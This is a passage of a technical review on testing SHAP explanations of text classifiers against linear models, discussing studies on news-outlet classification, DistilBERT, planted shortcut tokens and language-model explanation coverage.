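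Létoffé and colleagues also compared SHAP's rankings with their own on real models. For logistic regression, the agreement was weak but above chance, as one would expect of two methods that measure different things. Their agreement score covers the top five features and gives most weight to the first few. With the settings they used, a perfect match scores about 0.97, and random rankings would average about 0.13 on the Adult income data, which has 14 features, and 0.30 on Corral, a small artificial dataset with six. Logistic regression averaged 0.31 to 0.37 on Adult and 0.50 to 0.53 on Corral. Their description of the results across all models as "essentially no correlation" is therefore too strong for logistic regression.

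*Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) reports a result that sounds similar but has a different cause. Of the input features SHAP marked as relevant, 47% had no connection to the network's hidden layer. With independent fill-in, the exact SHAP value is zero for any feature the model ignores, so their nonzero scores must come from estimation error or a different fill-in method.

In text, the logical criterion would be little help in ranking features. With 30,000 features, so many words could change an article's predicted class that a set guaranteeing the prediction would usually have to hold a great many of them fixed, including words absent from the article.

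### Removal and shuffling in a text study

Someone who repeated the news study could add both controls with little computation, since a logistic regression trains quickly. The analyst would first list the outlet names, then replace every one of them in the text with the same placeholder before computing TF-IDF values. This removes "tass the" along with "tass". The placeholder keeps the words on either side from forming new pairs, and the analyst would leave every n-gram that contains it out of the vocabulary. The analyst would then retrain the model and choose its penalty again.

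The loss of accuracy is hard to interpret without a comparison, so the analyst should also remove perhaps 20 random groups of words of the same size and with similar document frequencies. The analyst should also test removing function words, because Bašić and colleagues considered them irrelevant. If the model uses names to recognise outlets, removing the names should reduce accuracy more than removing a random group does when the test articles come from familiar outlets, but reduce it only slightly when the outlets are new. If accuracy does not fall on familiar outlets, that would show only that the model can do without the names, since it may use house style and other clues instead.

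Overall accuracy can hide the effect of removing a single name. If a name occurs in 60 of the 6,000 test articles (1%) and removing it causes 12 more errors in them, accuracy falls by 20 percentage points in those articles but by only 0.2 points overall. The analyst should therefore report both figures. The analyst should also remove related features together as well as one at a time.

For the shuffling control, the analyst would treat each article's counts of all outlet names as a block and randomly reassign the blocks among the training articles. This preserves how often each name occurs and which names occur together, but breaks their link with the labels and the rest of the text. After retraining, the grouped SHAP importance of the shuffled names shows how much importance a meaningless set of equally rare words would receive. To avoid HLA's problem in the neoantigen study, the analyst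 should shuffle only the names and compare the SHAP values themselves instead of shares of a total. The comparison should also use test articles with their names unshuffled, because a memorised word looks just as important as a useful one on the training articles.

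## Using a linear model to judge explanations of neural text classifiers

Bašić and colleagues tested SHAP on logistic regression to find out how far they could trust SHAP's explanations of DistilBERT, the neural language model they had trained on the same news articles. DistilBERT has no coefficients to check SHAP against. It processes each word together with the rest of the text, so the effect of a word depends on its neighbours and position.

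### The DistilBERT explanations

Averaging SHAP values over the whole dataset would have taken too much computation for DistilBERT, so the team read several dozen explanations of single articles by hand. Function words were again prominent among the top 20 features. In one article, the chart highlighted "is it on", "each and" and "and then after that I", and 10 of the top 20 features were punctuation marks. Punctuation appeared less often in other explanations, but it seemed much more common when DistilBERT had misclassified the article. The team suggests that it may indicate uncertainty. Punctuation could not have appeared in the logistic regression's explanations, because scikit-learn discards it when splitting text into words.

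In another article, about a figure-skating championship, SHAP counted "skating" as evidence of unreliable news in the headline but of reliable news in the first sentence. The skater's name, "Zagitova", counted strongly towards "unreliable" in the headline but was not highlighted in the first sentence. Bašić and colleagues accept that DistilBERT represents a word differently in different contexts, but think it unlikely that two such similar contexts would make so much difference.

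These results don't show that SHAP was wrong about DistilBERT. Outlets punctuate differently, and a neural model can learn those differences. A bag of words adds both occurrences of "skating" into one count, whereas DistilBERT can treat the one in the headline differently. Deleting each occurrence in turn would show whether they move the prediction in opposite directions, but the team doesn't report doing this.

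The software may also account for some of the function words. For neural text models, the SHAP library by default splits the text into nested groups of neighbouring tokens (words or pieces of words). If it reaches its limit on model queries before splitting a group, it divides the group's value equally among the tokens, so "and" can get credit that belongs to the word beside it. Bašić and colleagues don't say which settings they used, but highlighted phrases like "and then after that I" would be consistent with this equal division.

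### Two ways to use the linear model

A researcher can test SHAP on a linear model and apply the conclusion to a neural one, as Bašić and colleagues did, or compare SHAP's explanation of the neural model directly with the linear model's largest coefficients. The direct comparison is easier to do but harder to interpret, because a mismatch can mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the two models use different words.

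*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), for example, cites two studies in which BERT, the larger model that DistilBERT imitates, learned to ignore most of a film review's text if it contained a rating such as "7 / 10". A logistic regression on single words can't do this, because "7" adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever surrounds it. An accurate explanation of BERT would rank the rating first, and a comparison with the logistic regression's coefficients would count that as an error.

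A good match between SHAP and a linear model is also ambiguous. *Ben-Misandry* (2026) describes a neural classifier of hateful comments in Bengali. For one comment, SHAP highlighted the word with the highest log-odds for the comment's class in the data. The paper warns that this match shows only consistency within the dataset, because a language model wrote the comments and may have used a narrower range of phrases than real people would. The classifier, SHAP and the word statistics could all reflect the same artificial pattern.

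### Models that agree on the label and disagree on the features

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) measured how much accurate explanations of different models differ. The study trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 tabular datasets, with three random seeds each. It compared explanations only on test rows for which all five models predicted the same class, on average 68.3% of the test rows. For each of these rows, Thackshanaramana computed every model's SHAP values and the Spearman correlation between the values for each pair of models, which gave 93,510 comparisons.

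The average correlation was 0.676 for pairs of tree-based models and 0.415 for pairs of a tree-based model and the logistic regression. Across all pairs, 35.4% of correlations were below 0.5. A further experiment added small neural networks.

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
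| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

A neural network's SHAP ranking matched a linear model's almost as well as it matched another neural network's. A correlation of about 0.5 between a neural model's explanation and a linear model's is therefore poor evidence of an error in SHAP. Model type can't fully explain the disagreement either, because neural networks' rankings also differ so much from each other. Thackshanaramana attributes the differences among neural networks to the random starting point and order of training, and calls them a limitation of the paper's account. In Lai and colleagues' study of reviews, even changing the penalty on a linear SVM altered its top ten words.

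The numbers probably overstate the effect of model type. Two models that give the same label can still differ greatly in their log-odds, with one assigning that label a probability of 51% and the other 99%. The SHAP values also came from different algorithms, an exact one for trees and KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples for logistic regression. That may be too few samples to determine SHAP values for the 856 text features in the CNAE-9 dataset, which had one of the highest rates of disagreement, 61.4%.

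The paper's central control is weaker than it looks. Thackshanaramana trained pairs of XGBoost models (a tree-based method) on identical data with different seeds to rule out random variation in training. The SHAP rankings within each pair correlated at exactly 1.000, against 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. But the study used XGBoost's default settings, which do not randomly sample rows or features. Changing the seed therefore changes nothing, and the control most likely compared each model with a copy of itself.

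### What the proof assumes

Thackshanaramana also offers a proof that the gap between model types is unavoidable. It assumes that the true relationship between features and label contains at least one interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Tree-based models can represent this interaction, but linear models can't. According to the proof, with enough data, the SHAP values of two tree-based models become identical, while those of a tree-based model and a linear model still rank some features differently.

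The assumption isn't enough for the conclusion. Suppose the true log-odds are

10x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂ − 5.5

where x₁ and x₂ are independent yes/no features, each equal to 1 half the time. A small tree can represent this exactly. The best linear approximation has coefficients of 10.05 and 1.05, and it gives the same label for all four possible inputs. In both models, the SHAP value of x₁ is about 5 in absolute size and that of x₂ about 0.5, with the same signs. The rankings are identical for every input, even though there is an interaction. The proof treats any interaction as strong enough to reverse some ranks.

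It also confuses labels with log-odds. In the step about two tree-based models, it infers equal SHAP values from equal labels. That is valid if SHAP explains the labels, but then a linear model that gave the same labels for all inputs would also have the same SHAP values, and the gap would disappear. If SHAP explains log-odds or probabilities, equal labels don't imply equal SHAP values.

A gap can also arise without an interaction. If the risk of an illness is high for the young and the old but low in between, a tree can capture the effect of age and a linear model can't, even though age doesn't interact with any other feature. The claim that explanations depend on model type therefore rests on the experiments, which covered tables and, in a preliminary test, images of digits. Thackshanaramana leaves language models as an open question.

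### Written explanations compared with linear features

Patil (2025), in *Framework for Machine Evaluation of Reasoning Completeness in Large Language Models*, directly compared plain-English explanations with a linear model in this way. The language model DeepSeek-R1 classified texts and wrote a reason for each decision. Patil then used a linear classifier trained on TF-IDF values to find the five most influential words or word pairs in each text, and separated those that supported the class from those that counted against it. Coverage is the share of these features that the written explanation mentions. A revised version of the study used both a logistic regression and a linear SVM on three datasets: short descriptions of entities such as albums and companies (WikiOntology), news items (AG News) and film reviews (IMDb).

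| Dataset | Linear model | Supporting features, label right | Supporting features, label wrong | Contradicting features, label right | Contradicting features, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology | Logistic regression | 0.515 | 0.302 | 0.120 | 0.211 |
| WikiOntology | SVM | 0.516 | 0.286 | 0.134 | 0.231 |
| AG News | Logistic regression | 0.534 | 0.472 | 0.154 | 0.247 |
| AG News | SVM | 0.542 | 0.413 | 0.157 | 0.294 |
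| IMDb | Logistic regression | 0.277 | 0.212 | 0.130 | 0.198 |
| IMDb | SVM | 0.282 | 0.188 | 0.112 | 0.205 |

When DeepSeek-R1 was right, its explanations mentioned about half of the supporting features on the two topic datasets and just over a quarter on IMDb. When it was wrong, they mentioned fewer supporting and more contradicting features. An earlier version of the study included a dataset with 27 emotions, where this difference almost disappeared.

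This pattern may follow largely from the definitions. Patil describes the contradicting features in some places as opposing the predicted label and in others as opposing the true label. If they oppose the true label, an explanation supporting a wrong label will naturally mention them, however the model reached its decision. The absolute figures also depend on the length of the explanations, since one that repeated the whole text would have a coverage of 1.

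Patil tested on AG News whether the features affected the language model's predictions. The model's accuracy was 84.75% with supporting features removed, 85.37% with random ones removed, and 87.68% with contradicting ones removed. Compared with random removal, removing the supporting features turned 276 right answers wrong and 230 wrong answers right. If the two kinds of change were equally likely, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. By the same comparison, removing the contradicting features turned 98 right answers wrong and 270 wrong answers right, which is much stronger evidence that these words affect the model's predictions.

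DeepSeek-R1 is sensitive to some of the cues a linear model uses, and its explanations often mention such cues. But even when its label is right, the explanations omit half of the supporting features, and coverage can't show whether those features affected the label. Patil acknowledges that the figures measure alignment with an outside reference, not faithfulness to the language model's own decision process.

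### Planting a word that the model has to use

Bastings and colleagues avoided the second model by controlling what the neural model learns. They copied some examples from existing text datasets, inserted made-up tokens into the copies and set the copies' labels according to those tokens. The copies enlarged each dataset by 20%. In the simplest version, one token means "positive" and another means "negative". In a harder version, the token determines the label only if a second made-up token is also present, and in a third, the order of two tokens determines the label.

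They then checked that the models had learned the rule. On test texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens, models trained on the enlarged data were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate. This shows that the models trained on the enlarged data rely on the planted tokens in those texts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the words human readers mark as evidence can't show what a model relies on.

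The score is precision, the share of planted tokens among the top one or two tokens in an explanation. The table gives its range over three datasets for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text word by word.

| Method | Model | One token | Token plus context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | BERT | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Length of the gradient | LSTM | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
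| Gradient × input | BERT | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Gradient × input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | BERT | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

The study didn't include SHAP, but it did test gradient × input, which on a linear model gives the same values as SHAP with a background of zero. A linear test therefore can't distinguish the two methods. Gradient × input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM but missed the token in 41% to 71% of texts on BERT, so a perfect score on a simple model evidently doesn't guarantee even a moderate one on BERT.

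Small choices in how the explanations were computed also affected precision. Each token's gradient has many components, and averaging them instead of taking their overall length lowered precision on BERT from about 0.99 to about 0.4. LIME's precision depended on which token replaced deleted words. On short film-review sentences with the token-plus-context rule, it was 0.88 with BERT's token for unknown words and 0.62 with BERT's mask token. SHAP also needs a replacement for withheld words, so its results could vary in the same way.

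Made-up tokens are easier to isolate than an outlet's name, because the name occurs alongside other signs of the same outlet. The published scores also come from a single training run per model.

### Later tests with known words

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) also inserts shortcuts into film reviews, but it compares its own method with LIME and Integrated Gradients. One review had no inserted shortcut but ended in "Rating: 4/10". The paper's method gave "10" by far the highest score in that review, which is another sign that neural models use ratings.

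Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) do include SHAP in their test, *GECOBench*. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia pages about classic novels, altered each by hand into female, male and non-binary versions that differ only in words such as "she" and "uncle", and trained BERT to tell the versions apart. No other word carries information about the label, so a good explanation should place all its importance on the gendered words. In the journal version, Integrated Gradients did best against random scores, and LIME and Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation) were also among the best methods. KernelSHAP was not listed among them. However, Captum, the software library used, draws only 25 subsets for KernelSHAP by default, which is too few to determine the values in a sentence of 30 tokens. This makes it a poor test of accurately computed SHAP values.

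No explanation method on any version of BERT matched a simple baseline, the covariance between each word's TF-IDF value and the label. The baseline scores well because the gendered words have a nearly linear relationship with the label. It is computed without BERT, so it would give the same list of words if BERT had learned something else. An accurate explanation can also lose points, because BERT learned associations between gender and other words in its earlier training, and if it still uses them, an accurate explanation would include them. Scores were higher for a small attention model trained from scratch on only these sentences.

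In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) expressed the internal activity of GPT-2, a small neural language model, as 32,768 features, most of which are zero for any given text. They used a linear model, logistic regression, to predict from these features whether film-review sentences were positive. It was 76.1% accurate, and they computed its exact SHAP values with LinearSHAP. They then raised 116 of the features inside GPT-2, one at a time, and measured how GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

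The size of the averaged SHAP values correlated at 0.256 with the size of these changes, compared with 0.096 for the logistic regression's coefficients. For direction, the correlation was −0.054 for SHAP and 0.410 for the coefficients. If the averages were of signed values, SHAP's failure on direction is expected, because a linear model's signed SHAP values average to zero over the background. The SHAP values were exact for the logistic regression, so computational errors can't explain their modest correlation on size. But GPT-2 need not use a feature the way a classifier trained on its activity does.

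The researchers also edited sentences in ways that had a known effect. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, the SHAP and gradient-based scores identified the changed features with an AUC of 0.792. When they deleted a sentiment word, the AUC was 0.520, close to the chance level of 0.5. For the linear model, the formula may explain the lower score. A feature that has fallen to zero gets a SHAP value equal to the negative of its coefficient times its average, and that average is tiny if the feature is rarely active.

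### How much a linear test can support

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, make a general argument for testing explanations on easy cases. If a method gives the expected answers where people know what to expect, they can trust it more in complicated cases where they don't. They explained the sentiment score that FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text, gave a sentence about a company reporting strong quarterly earnings. The sentence scored 0.94, against −0.04 for a neutral baseline sentence, and "strong" received 0.95 of the difference of 0.98. They also proved that, in both neural and linear models, a word's Shapley value can't be negative if replacing its baseline with the word doesn't lower the score in any context.

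A linear model is a sensible minimum check because its contributions are known exactly, the test takes little effort, and there is no obvious reason to trust a method on BERT if it gets those contributions wrong. A failure can also expose a wrong setting, such as a filter that removes weak features. But the test is valid only if correct SHAP values would match the reference. They would not match the coefficient list used in the news study, so the 18 matches out of 50 give no reason to distrust SHAP on DistilBERT.

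Passing the test on a linear model is weaker evidence about a neural classifier than failing it, partly because the software may not run the same procedure on both models. Shanto and colleagues used coefficient × TF-IDF value for their linear SVM, but masked words and queried the model again for their transformers. Success with the formula is not evidence that the masking works. KernelSHAP is a better candidate for a shared test because it needs only a model's outputs. For text, it runs the model on partly masked copies, as *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes. But words interact in a neural model, so the estimates depend on which subsets of words the software samples.

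The number of token subsets makes exact Shapley values impractical for long texts. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) computes them for BERT only on texts of up to 15 tokens, and a 15-token text has 32,768 subsets. For longer texts, including IMDb reviews, it samples 100 subsets per text. KernelSHAP could not determine the values of 200 tokens from 100 subsets even if the model were linear.

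Testing SHAP on a linear model also can't reveal problems caused by masked text, because a word's effect in a linear model is the same whether or not other words are missing. A neural model may respond erratically to a review with half its words missing, since ordinary training data contains nothing like it. SHAP values will correctly reflect that response, but the response may have little to do with how the model classifies normal reviews.

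One weakness of the averaged ranking also applies to neural models, because averaging can hide features that matter in only a few articles. A made-up outlet name planted in 1% of the news articles could rank first in DistilBERT's explanation of each of those articles and still rank below the comma in the average over all articles.
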